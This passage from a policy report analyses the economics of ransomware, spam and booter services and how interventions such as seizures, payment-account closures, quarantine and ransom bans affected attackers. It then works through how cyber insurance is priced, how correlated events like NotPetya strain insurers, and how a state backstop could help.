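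Supporters of a ban argue that gangs would stop attacking people who can't pay. They add that firms would have more reason to keep good backups, since they could no longer plan to pay a ransom. Opponents reply that the first victims would bear all the losses until the gangs stopped. In the ten-victim example, a ban imposed when the ransom is $500 raises the victims' total loss from $5,000 to $19,000. It would cost them nothing extra if the attacker already charged each one the full value of the files. When the victim is a hospital that can't treat patients, the harm goes beyond money. Some firms would also pay in secret and stop reporting attacks, so the police would lose information.

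Existing laws are mostly narrower than a general ban on ransom payments. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 barred state and local government bodies from paying. Under sanctions law, the American government can punish anyone who pays a sanctioned group, even unknowingly. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Since May 2025, Australia has instead required larger businesses to report any ransom they pay. A partial ban may push gangs towards victims it doesn't cover, most obviously private firms.

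When attacks are cheaper, a ban on ransom payments also has to prevent more payments to make them unprofitable. Suppose that access to a network costs $439, the attacker's labour costs $2,000 and each victim who pays hands over $60,000. Attacks then break even if about 4% of victims pay, so a ban that cut the payment rate from 20% to 3% would make them unprofitable. If automation reduced the labour cost to $10, attacks would break even with less than 1% of victims paying, and the same ban would leave them profitable.

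## Natural experiments: what has raised attackers' costs

The effects of a general ban on ransom payments are still disputed, but police, card companies and internet providers have several times made other attacks harder almost overnight. Economists call these events natural experiments. Researchers can compare attacks before and after them, and sometimes between places they affected and places they didn't. The results are weaker than evidence from a randomized trial because something else may have changed at the same time.

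### Making senders pay in computing

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed what is now called proof-of-work, in which anyone sending an email must first solve a puzzle that takes a computer some time. The recipient can check the answer almost instantly. Email providers never adopted it widely, so the evidence on it comes from calculations rather than before-and-after comparisons.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to buy, power and connect, and the spammer might want to earn another $1 a day from it. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and that price could return if puzzles made spam scarce. At that price, a machine would cover the $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

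But spammers were already moving to hijacked machines, which would solve the puzzles without their owners knowing. Spammers were sending about 47 billion emails a day, and everybody else about 25 billion. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting spammers to 250 million emails a day. If they controlled a million machines, each could send only 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. With ten million machines, it would have to take nearly an hour.

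The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so a daily limit of 250 left little room for busy users. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that between 0.6% and 1.6% sent more in a day than the limits would allow. Between 5% and 13% would have exceeded an hourly limit, since many people switched on their computers only shortly before sending email.

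A puzzle that a computer must solve before sending each email can hurt an attacker who pays nothing for computing, because it limits how many emails each stolen machine can send. At the $7.86 of sales per million emails that Kanich and colleagues measured, a machine sending 47,000 emails a day would bring in 37 cents. A machine limited to 250 emails a day would bring in a fifth of a cent. An infected American machine sold for 10 to 18 cents in 2011, so at the lower rate it would take two or three months to earn back its price. The scheme failed in Laurie and Clayton's analysis because a puzzle that hard would also stop too many honest senders.

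Later proposals tried to require puzzles only for suspicious email. Adam Back, who invented the puzzle system hashcash, pointed to a scheme that required a puzzle only for first contact with a stranger. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that such approaches might change the calculations but brought their own complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested setting puzzles only for email that a filter already suspected. CircleID describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to track each computer's reputation, since a computer that suddenly starts sending email is over 95% likely to be sending spam. All these schemes need a way to recognize probable spammers, so the puzzle only supplements the filter. A hijacked computer also has a good reputation if its owner has sent email for years.

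*Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) revives the idea for small connected devices, combining puzzles with decoys, delays and padded replies. On a test network of 20 devices, this combination made password guessing 32 times slower and cut its success rate from 100% to 62%. Singh and colleagues estimate that 10,000 guesses cost the attacker $147, with about $3 for computing and the rest for time spent waiting, valued at $50 an hour. Their stated inputs give 32 cents for computing and about $1,440 for waiting, so the amounts are unreliable, but waiting is at least 98% of the cost in both versions.

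An attacker pays nothing to keep a program waiting on a stolen machine. The delays add up to 29 hours, or about 17 minutes if the attacker spreads the guesses over 100 hijacked machines. Singh and colleagues do not expect to deter states with near-zero marginal costs, or attacks that need only one attempt. A criminal with a botnet has much the same costs as those states.

### Cutting off the control servers

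On 11 November 2008 two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm, after the *Washington Post* showed them what its customers were doing. Six large botnets had their control servers there. The machines in those botnets stayed infected but stopped receiving commands.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examines seven weeks of email arriving at a British provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped sharply after the shutdown, while legitimate email, a useful comparison, hardly changed. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another company, its botnets started sending again, so the earlier drop is very unlikely to have been a coincidence.

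Estimates of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. Clayton also found that blocklists caught a smaller share of spam after the disconnection. The provider had rejected 900,000 emails to nonexistent addresses on some days before the disconnection, but rejected about 50,000 a day afterwards. Much of the missing spam was therefore the kind that filters stopped most easily, so people's inboxes improved less than the drop in total spam suggests.

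The operators recovered within a few months. eWeek's *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* reported that the security company Symantec was again seeing as much spam as before. Clayton, citing Google figures from March 2009, called the reduction temporary.

### Closing the merchant accounts

Levchenko and colleagues found that a few banks handled the card payments for nearly all the spam-advertised goods they studied. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tested whether targeting sellers' accounts at these banks worked. Over two years they placed 676 orders with 40 sales programs for medicines and pirated software, and 429 went through. From November 2011, brand owners made their own undercover purchases, identified the seller's bank and complained to the card companies, which could fine the bank.

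Nearly all the accounts named in complaints fell out of use within 30 days. The table compares what happened next with what happened after other accounts fell out of use without a known complaint.

| After the account fell out of use | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller moved to another bank | 45% | 69% |
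| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The complaints mainly forced sellers to change banks, which is expensive. Banks typically withheld 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, so a seller who forfeited that money lost the equivalent of 9 to 18 days of revenue, which in many cases could exceed $1 million.

The result was more dramatic for pirated software. One large manufacturer complained about every program's account and then about each replacement. The operators of one program told their advertisers that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing. A forum user wrote that all such programs had closed, but two kept their accounts by dropping that manufacturer's products. No further order succeeded on 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew a complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. Chance could explain the difference between such small numbers,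 so the evidence that complaints worked comes more from the timing and from what the sellers said.

Sellers of medicines faced less thorough pressure and mostly survived. Many disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share of their transactions carrying a false category rose from about 10% to nearly 70% by the end of the study. Some demanded identity documents from new customers to keep out undercover buyers, and one advertiser said only about a tenth of his orders were now going through.

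McCoy and colleagues measured sellers' access to payment, not the amount of spam. Spam declined in 2012, but cheap legal advertising may explain part of that. Their data end in mid-2012, so they show that the pressure on software sellers lasted for months but not whether it lasted for years.

Attack services can struggle to move customers to another payment method. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) used the leaked database of vDOS, a service that attacked websites for a fee, to examine its switch to Bitcoin after it lost access to PayPal. Few of the customers who had used ordinary payment services switched to Bitcoin. A related study put the share of PayPal customers who switched at 11%, but vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

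### Seizing the shops

Services like vDOS, known as booters, flood a target with traffic for $10 to $20 a month. Many bounce their traffic off other people's badly configured servers, which send large, unrequested replies to the victim. Researchers can count these attacks week by week by running decoy servers that attackers try to use in this way.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared these counts with the numbers expected from the trend and the time of year. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a larger operation that began in 2022. The first five rows below come from the 2019 paper and the last two from the 2025 paper.

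| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
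| Police seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | no clear effect | none |

These are probably upper estimates. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips and then matched them to known events, so some of the matches are likely to be coincidences, and they are cautious about cause and effect. Other court cases in the same period left no visible dip. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic data from an internet exchange and two providers, also found only a temporary reduction after the December 2018 seizures.

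Christmas makes the effect of the December 2022 seizures particularly hard to isolate, because attacks often fall then anyway. Converted into percentages, Vu and colleagues' results for one network of decoys show a 39% fall after the seizures and a 37% fall the previous Christmas, when there was no comparable operation. For one common type of attack, a security company's records show a 16% fall in 2022 and an 18% fall the year before. Data from a second decoy network do support an effect, with a 43% fall in 2022 and no significant change the year before.

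Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May 2023 came back, typically within two days. The new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers moved to new booters or to other kinds of attack, but they couldn't follow individual customers. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures.

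Repeated seizures may still discourage people from running or using booters. Of the 23 operators who didn't return after the first round, two advertised their sites or source code for sale or looked for freelance work, and the others left quietly. Some of the researchers argue in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) that police should aim for a market that "never feels stable again" rather than hope to eliminate it.

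### Warning the customers

Many booter customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Only people in Britain saw the advertisements, so Collier and colleagues could use other countries as a comparison group.

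When attacks on British and American targets are scaled to the same starting level, the British trend had a slope of 3.2 during 2017 and the American one 5.3. During the advertising campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British one fell to −0.1. Attacks on British targets began growing again a few months after the advertisements stopped. Vu and colleagues estimate that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

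This is some of the best evidence on booters, because anything that affected both countries equally can't explain the gap. But it compares only two countries, and British police were active in other ways too. The results suggest that the advertisements kept new customers away, but are weaker evidence on whether they changed existing customers' habits.

### Quarantining infected homes

Some internet providers put a customer with an infected device into a "walled garden", which blocks nearly all internet access and displays instructions for cleaning up. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,736 such quarantines, affecting 1,208 customers of one provider in 2017. According to a presentation by Noroozian, half of the infections were cleaned up, and the provider quarantined most customers only once.

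*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin and colleagues, 2019) combined observation with a randomized trial, covering 220 customers whose devices Mirai had infected. Quarantine removed 92% of infections within 14 days. Emailing customers had no visible effect compared with doing nothing. But 58% to 74% of infections disappeared even where the internet provider did nothing, so only the difference can be attributed to quarantine. Mirai is unusually easy to remove, because restarting a device clears it. Customers who had removed it were rarely reinfected in the next five months.

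That difference can decide whether a worm spreads. If infections disappear at a steady rate, these figures imply an average life of 10 to 16 days without quarantine and about 5.5 days with it. If each infected device captures another every ten days, it captures between 1 and 1.6 others in its lifetime without quarantine, so the infection persists or grows. With quarantine it captures about 0.55, and the infection dies out. This calculation assumes that providers notice infections promptly, which is harder if the worm produces little detectable activity.

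### What would still work against a worm without a central server?

AI worms that run on their victims' machines are publicly known only from laboratories, so the last column below is inferred from how each intervention works.

| Stage | Intervention | How long the measured effect lasted | Against a worm with no central server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control servers | Disconnecting McColo | A few months at most | Nothing to disconnect |
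| Payment | Closing card accounts | At least months for pirated software | Works only if the operator needs card payments |
| Shops | Seizing booters | Up to 10 weeks | Works only if the operator sells a service |
| Customers | Search advertisements | Seven or eight months | Works only if the operator sells to the public |
| People | Sentencing operators | 3 to 8 weeks, if any | Copies already released keep running |
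| Machines | Quarantine | At least five months for cleaned-up homes | Still works if the provider can spot infections |

Quarantine looks the most promising because a worm always needs its victims' internet connections. It works best against household devices, which their internet provider can isolate. Inside a company's network, the company has to isolate infected machines itself.

Puzzles and delays would do much less against a worm that chooses its attacks carefully. If a worm sends 300 requests to each machine it tries to enter, and each request takes eight extra seconds, it loses 40 minutes per attempt. The worm that Guan and colleagues built made seven or eight attempts a day, so it would lose about five hours a day in total, spread across as many as 20 copies. The same delay could still make a difference against password guessing, which takes thousands of requests.

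Payment remains a weak point for any operator who wants money, but the experience with merchant accounts doesn't carry over directly to ransomware. A teenager who can't use PayPal to attack a gaming rival can give up, as most vDOS customers apparently did, but a company that has lost its files has a much stronger reason to learn how to buy Bitcoin.

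## Cyber insurance: claims, pricing and shared shocks

Quarantine and similar measures stop some attacks, and a firm can insure against part of the cost of the rest. A typical policy covers lost business, data recovery, ransoms, claims from customers whose data leaked, and the fees of specialists who deal with the attack.

### How a premium is built

A premium has three main parts. The expected loss is what the insurer pays out on an average policy in an average year. Expenses include brokers' commission, staff and the cost of handling claims. The risk load pays investors a return on capital, the money they supply so that the insurer can still pay everyone in a bad year.

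Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $10,000 in losses per policy. If the losses are independent, a 1-in-200 bad year has about 19 claims. To cover such a year, the insurer needs $9 million of capital on top of the $10 million in expected claims. If investors want an 8% annual return, that capital costs $720 per policy, and the premium before expenses is about $10,700.

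Now suppose that half of the expected loss comes from a single event, such as a worm, that strikes once in 50 years and hits a quarter of the policyholders. Each firm still has a 1% chance of a loss in any year, but the 1-in-200 year now produces about 255 claims. Because the losses are correlated, the insurer needs $245 million of capital and the premium rises to $29,600, though the expected loss hasn't changed.

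The table adds three variations, all before expenses.

| | Expected loss | Claims in a 1-in-200 year | Risk load | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate losses, 1% a year | $10,000 | 19 | $720 | $10,720 |
| Separate losses, 2% a year | $20,000 | 32 | $960 | $20,960 |
| Half from a shared event | $10,000 | 255 | $19,600 | $29,600 |
| Shared event twice as frequent | $15,000 | 255 | $19,200 | $34,200 |
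| Shared event twice as wide | $15,000 | 505 | $39,200 | $54,200 |

If separate attacks become twice as common, the premium roughly doubles, but the risk is no harder to insure. In the last two rows, the expected loss is $5,000 higher than in the third. Doubling the frequency of the shared event adds only $4,600 to the premium, because the insurer already holds the capital for it, while doubling the number of policyholders it reaches adds $24,600. Cheap attacks would therefore raise premiums most if they let one event reach more policyholders.

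Expenses matter most for small policies. Many small firms get their cyber cover as an endorsement, an addition to another business policy. The average endorsement cost about $80 in 2025, calculated from the American regulators' figures reported in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). That $80 wouldn't pay a specialist for an hour to check the firm's security. If cheap attacks bring many more claims, the cost of handling them will rise with their number, even if each claim is small.

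### Which losses arrive together?

In 2010 the economists Rainer Böhme and Galina Schwartz published a common framework for models of the cyber insurance market. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *Modeling Cyber-Insurance*, the framework covers three properties of cyber risk: one firm's security affects other firms, losses are correlated, and insurers and clients know different things. Böhme and Schwartz noticed that people who argued informally for cyber insurance expected it to improve security, while formal models often cast doubt on whether a market could work at all. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) presented the framework to actuaries.

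The third property can shrink a market even without correlation. Suppose half of the firms have a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss and half have a 1.5% chance, and the insurer can't tell them apart. It must charge each firm at least $10,000, which is twice the expected loss of the safer firms. If the safer firms don't buy insurance at that price, only the riskier firms remain and the price has to rise to $15,000.

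Some kinds of attack are much more likely than others to hit many machines or firms at once. Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* describes a 2006 paper in which Böhme and Gaurav Kataria classified risks by their correlation among the machines inside one firm and their correlation across firms. A firm wants insurance when it could lose all its machines at once, but correlation across firms makes insurance expensive to supply. The best risks to insure are therefore those that can cripple one firm but rarely spread to others, such as attacks by a dishonest employee.

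Cheap attacks could cause either separate losses or shared events. An AI agent that finds a different way into each firm would make losses more common but leave them mostly separate, as in the second row of the table. A gang that uses one flaw to rob hundreds of firms in a weekend, as CL0P has done, causes a shared event. A worm like the Toronto one, which attacks each machine differently, would still cause a shared event, because one release could hit many companies in the same few weeks.

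A cloud outage can affect many policyholders at once, even without an attacker. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, reports that three companies provide more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure and that each had a significant outage in 2025. Insurers often can't see which suppliers their clients' suppliers depend on, so they may not know how many of their policies one failure could affect.

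### How insurers set their prices

Sasha Romanosky and colleagues read the policies and pricing rules that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Their abstract, which Schneier (2017) quotes in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, reports surprising variation in how insurers set prices. Many charged a flat rate based on expected loss, which gives a firm no financial reason to protect itself better. Others adjusted the rate for the firm's revenue, its industry and the amount of cover, and the most sophisticated also used the firm's answers to questions about its security.

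According to Currat and colleagues, insurers now scan clients' systems from outside, buy security ratings and ask large firms for lists of their suppliers. To estimate losses from events that hit many clients at once, they use models that simulate disasters such as a long cloud outage. Three companies supply most of these models, which can give different estimates for the same set of policies.

Insurers need hypothetical disaster scenarios because past losses are a poor guide to future ones. A 1-in-50-year event has a 67% chance of not occurring in 20 years. An insurer in the example that went 20 years without the shared event would see five claims a year, conclude that the event didn't exist, and charge about $5,600 instead of $29,600. It would make steady profits until the event caused 250 extra claims, for which it had collected almost nothing. Currat and colleagues report that some people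 think insurers charge too much because they are cautious, while others think they charge too little because no truly systemic event has happened yet.

Prices also swing with insurers' recent losses and how much capital is available to back policies. Premiums rose sharply after ransomware claims jumped during the pandemic. Figures in the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, imply that domestic insurers' income per policy rose from about $685 in 2020 to $1,860 in 2022. Competition then pushed prices down. *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*, from Swiss Re, which insures insurers, reports that global rates fell by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, the fourth straight year of decline. Swiss Re expects total premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026.

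### What the claims show

If cheap attacks are reaching firms that criminals used to ignore, insurers should see more claims from small firms. The table gives US figures from the two NAIC reports and the insurer Chubb, mostly as reported by Hinton. The 2024 number of claims is calculated from the growth rate.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber policies in force | 4.37 million | 5.84 million |
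| Claims | about 47,000 | 56,323 |
| Claims per 100 policies | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Loss ratio (claims as a share of premium) | 48.7% | 53% |
| Chubb, large firms: claims per 100 policies | 15 | 10 |
| Chubb, large firms: average claim | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| Chubb, small and midsize firms: average claim | $215,000 | $142,000 |

Claims rose by 20% while the number of main cyber policies rose by 13.6%, so claims on those policies probably became slightly more common. Claims per policy fell overall, but this is misleading because most of the new policies were endorsements, which in 2024 made up 55% of policies and only 5% of the claims that insurers closed.

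The higher loss ratio doesn't show that attacks got worse either. An 8% fall in prices would have raised the ratio from 48.7% to 53% with no change in claims, and by early 2026 American prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row. Individual insurers' results are even harder to interpret. Starr's loss ratio, for example, was 96% in 2024 and under 4% in 2025.

Domestic insurers' premiums rose by about $380 million in 2025, but the rating agency AM Best attributed the market's apparent growth to Beazley moving business from an offshore company to the United States, according to Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Beazley's American premiums rose by $386 million, slightly more than the total increase.

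Claim costs seem to have shifted towards large firms, based on Chubb's figures. The expected cost per large client, calculated as the number of claims per client times the average claim, rose from $330,000 in 2024 to $440,000 in 2025. The average claim from small and midsize firms fell by a third, so insuring them became cheaper unless their claims became at least 50% more common. Currat and colleagues describe claim frequency as stable or falling in some parts of the market, which makes such an increase unlikely.

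The loss ratio on endorsements does fit the prediction, since it nearly doubled from 10.2% to 19.1%. But that is still only about $15 of claims for each $80 policy, and one year's rise could be chance.

Insurance claims also provide little information about the small firms that matter most for this question, because most of them have no cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that 5% to 10% of the smallest businesses buy cyber cover, 10% to 20% of other small ones, and 60% to 70% of large corporations. The small firms that buy it may be unusually careful. Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) reports that most claims in the company's data come from very small and small firms, but this mostly reflects how many such firms there are.

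The often-quoted figure that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses depends on a very uncertain estimate of total losses. Currat and colleagues cite published estimates of $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year. If insurers pay out half of their $16 billion in premiums, they cover 0.8% of the lower total and 0.08% of the higher one. The number of uninsured small firms is better evidence of a gap in coverage.

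### Does insurance make firms safer?

A firm that doesn't bear its own losses has less reason to prevent them. The firm in the Gordon and Loeb example is certain to be attacked and loses $10,000 if breached. Without insurance, it spends $1,740 on protection and has a 27% chance of a breach. If an insurer pays 80% of any loss and charges the same premium however much the firm spends on protection, the firm stands to lose only $2,000. It then spends about $225, and its chance of a breach rises to 61%.

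If the insurer requires at least $1,000 of protection, the firm spends exactly that, and its chance of a breach is 37.5%. The firm is much more secure than it would be if the insurer required nothing, but still less secure than it would be without insurance. A premium that changed with the firm's risk would bring its spending back to $1,740.

The real market may be close to the case with a fixed minimum. Interviewees told Currat and colleagues that insurers expect a basic level of security but that clients gain little from going beyond it. Such a minimum does the most good among the many firms that would otherwise have done less, but it may do harm among firms that would have done more. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) models insurers as a channel for security advice and concludes that insurance may reduce total spending on security.

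Evidence from practice is more favourable but not strong. Currat and colleagues cite studies that found better security among insured firms, but firms with good security also find it easier to get insurance. After the pandemic surge in ransomware, insurers began to demand measures such as a second login step and tested backups, and loss ratios then fell. But premiums per policy nearly tripled over the same period, which would have lowered loss ratios anyway.

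Insurance may also affect what criminals earn. In *Ransomware Economics* (2023), Tom Meurs and colleagues studied several hundred ransomware attacks in the Netherlands, using records from the police and an incident-response firm. Insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but those who did pay paid about 2.8 times as much.

One explanation is that insurance removes a cash limit. A firm that would lose $300,000 by refusing to pay a ransom may have only $100,000 to spend, but with an insurer's money it can pay up to $300,000. Thieves who find the policy among the stolen files also know how much to ask for. Some of the gap may come from other differences between insured and uninsured firms.

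If the 2.8-fold difference is entirely due to insurance, criminals' income depends on how many victims are insured. With 15% insured, as among small firms, average income per attack would be 27% higher than with none insured. With 65% insured, as among large corporations, it would be more than twice as high. Insurers could reduce payments by refusing more often, and at one insurer, Coalition, 86% of affected clients didn't pay in 2025. But each insurer gets only part of the benefit, because one with a tenth of the market would bear only about a tenth of the harm that a payment causes to later victims.

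### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017 a worm called NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data on computers around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid couldn't recover their files.

About 85% of the insured losses fell on property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks, according to figures that Currat and colleagues take from Swiss Re. Insurers call this unintended coverage "silent cyber". The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, put all American cyber premiums at roughly $2 billion a year in that period, so Merck's claim equaled about 70% of a year's premiums.

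Merck's insurers refused to pay for its NotPetya losses, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeal court agreed in May 2023. The exclusion required some connection to military action, and damage to a drug company through accounting software was too remote. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. A similar dispute between the food company Mondelez and its insurer Zurich, over about $100 million, had also ended in a settlement. The appeal ruling therefore covers old policy wording in one state, and who would pay for another attack like NotPetya remains unsettled.

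Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to state whether each policy covered cyberattacks, and it later required cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks even outside a war. Courts may not yet have tested the new wording. In a 2022 test by British regulators, silent cover, which comes from policies that neither include nor exclude cyberattacks, still accounted for around 7% of insurers' losses in hypothetical disasters. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that this silent exposure is creeping into property and casualty insurance.

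Excluding shared events makes insurance much cheaper. If the insurer in the example refused to cover the 1-in-50-year event, the premium before expenses would fall from $29,600 to about $5,600. But its clients would still bear half of their expected loss, and that half would come when their suppliers and customers were in trouble too.

The exclusion for state-backed attacks is also hard to apply, because somebody has to establish who launched the attack. Munich Re notes that the line between state and criminal groups is blurring. An AI worm that leaves no reused code, payment records or control server would give investigators even less evidence. A firm might wait years to learn whether its policy covered the damage, and the insurer couldn't be sure how much capital to hold in the meantime.

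### Other gaps in cover

Many cyber policies exclude failures of infrastructure such as electricity grids and undersea cables. Cover for business lost when a supplier fails often applies only to suppliers that the policy names. A separate crime policy may cover payments that fraudsters trick employees into making, or the cyber policy may cover them up to a low limit.

AI exclusions mostly concern harm caused by a client's own AI. From January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, covering harms such as defamation. When a criminal uses AI to break into a client's network, most cyber policies still treat it as a break-in. Currat and colleagues found that most cyber policies don't yet exclude AI risks, and that Munich Re saw no need for broad exclusions. Coverage remains unclear for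 some losses, such as damage by a client's own AI agent after an outsider has manipulated it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risk of AI failures hitting many policyholders at the same time as low for now, or manageable through exclusions. It predicts that this will change quickly as firms come to depend on a few model providers.

Bills for hijacked computing don't fit neatly into the usual categories of cover, because the thief takes no money from the victim and may damage nothing. Some insurers cover the fraudulent use of phone or cloud services under headings such as "service fraud" or "cryptojacking", often with a low limit. A policy that paid up to $250,000 of losses above $10,000 would reimburse the tyre shop in Brazil for $4,000 of its $14,000 bill, and the Mexican developers for about $72,000 of their $82,314. A firm with a $600,000 bill would bear $350,000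 itself, unless the AI company cancelled the charge.

Most such thefts are separate events, so in principle they are easy to insure. But an insurer has good reason to refuse cover to clients who could have capped their spending and didn't.

### Who pays in the worst year

Insurers pass much of their cyber risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Between 2022 and 2024 they passed on half to three-quarters of all cyber premiums. The five largest reinsurers take about 62% of this business and the ten largest 87%, according to the NAIC. Reinsurance spreads losses across countries and other kinds of insurance, but if two or three of these firms withdrew after a disaster, many insurers would have to cut back at the same time.

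Investors also take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds. They deposit money that the insurer can use if a defined disaster happens, and earn a high rate of interest if it doesn't. Insurers issued the first dedicated cyber bonds in 2023. Hinton reports that they sold more than $1.3 billion of them in 2025, about 8% of a year's global cyber premiums. No large cyber disaster has yet tested these bonds.

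Large companies still keep much of the risk themselves. Swiss Re estimates that the average large American corporation buys cover of up to $120 million, and that about ten losses a year would exceed that amount. A study by the broker Willis, described in Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026), found that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data-breach losses. Both findings can be right because the average loss is far smaller than the worst ones.

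### Will the risk stay insurable?

Modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re suggests that one malware event could cost insurers as much as a full year of global cyber premiums, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. Whether insurers can afford that depends on their profit margin in ordinary years. The NAIC cites a broker's finding that claims and expenses averaged 70% of premiums, leaving a margin of 30 cents on each dollar. After further price cuts and higher claims, the margin may be closer to 20 cents.

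If an event that costs one year's premiums happens once in 50 years, insurers need 10 cents of each premium dollar to cover it: 2 cents for the expected loss and 8 cents to pay for the capital, at the 8% rate used above. On these rough figures, current prices would cover an event costing up to two years' premiums. The event in the worked example costs more than eight years' premiums, which makes it far harsher than the industry's own modelling.

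Other facts support the view that the risk remains insurable. Insurers can change their prices every year, and did so drastically after 2020. Reinsurers also cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unlikely to strike in the same year as a cyber disaster, so the same capital can partly support all three. Capacity is plentiful, and Currat and colleagues think weak demand explains more of the insurance gap than a shortage of cover does. Munich Re expects AI agents to increase the number of attacks more than their severity in the near term, which would mainly raise the expected loss. AI can also help clients find and repair flaws before criminals use them.

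One argument against this view is that nobody has been able to check the models against a real catastrophe. If a worst-case event would cost five years' premiums rather than one, insurers would need 50 cents of each premium dollar to cover it, far more than they have. The industry's estimate also relies on exclusions working as written, and Merck's insurers found that theirs did not. Competition makes this worse, because an insurer that charges enough for a rare event loses clients in every quiet year to one that doesn't. In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global Ratings describes the sector as broadly profitable but warns of a growing risk of underpricing.

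Cheap attacks could also make a single event larger. Hinton cites CrowdStrike's estimate that the average time from a flaw's discovery to its use in attacks has fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to about ten hours. Firms that would once have repaired the flaw in time may now all be exposed at once. That would move the insurer towards the last row of the premium table, where the price rises fastest.

Current evidence suggests that insurers will keep covering separate attacks, even if these become much more common, though some small firms may not be able to afford the cover. Low prices are poor evidence that insurers could cover a worm that hits a large share of all firms at once, because prices would also be low if insurers had underestimated the risk, until such a worm struck.

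### A state backstop

Several governments already share the risk of terrorism with insurers. Britain's Pool Re, set up in 1993, has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018. France's scheme has an unlimited state guarantee, but its cyber cover also applies only to physical damage. The American programme pays only if the government certifies an attack as terrorism. The German and Dutch schemes also cover some non-physical damage. A worm that criminals released for profit would probably fall outside all of these schemes. Outside Germany and the Netherlands, most of the damage from another NotPetya would probably not be covered by them either.

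A broader backstop could make insurance much cheaper. Suppose the government in the worked example pays every claim after the first 50 in a year. It would pay about $205 million once in 50 years, or $4,100 per policy a year on average, and could charge insurers that amount. The insurers would need capital only for the first 50 claims. The premium before expenses would then be about $13,500, compared with $29,600 without the backstop.

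The saving arises because a government can borrow after a disaster instead of holding capital in advance. Taxpayers carry the risk and could lose heavily if the government underestimates how often such events happen or how far they spread.

A backstop also gives insurers less reason to limit shared events. If the worm hit half of the policyholders instead of a quarter, the insurers would still pay only the first 50 claims, while the government's average cost would rise from $4.1 million to $9.1 million a year. Insurers would have little reason to charge more to clients who all depended on the same software, unless the government's fee rose with that dependence.

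## Liability: who the law makes pay

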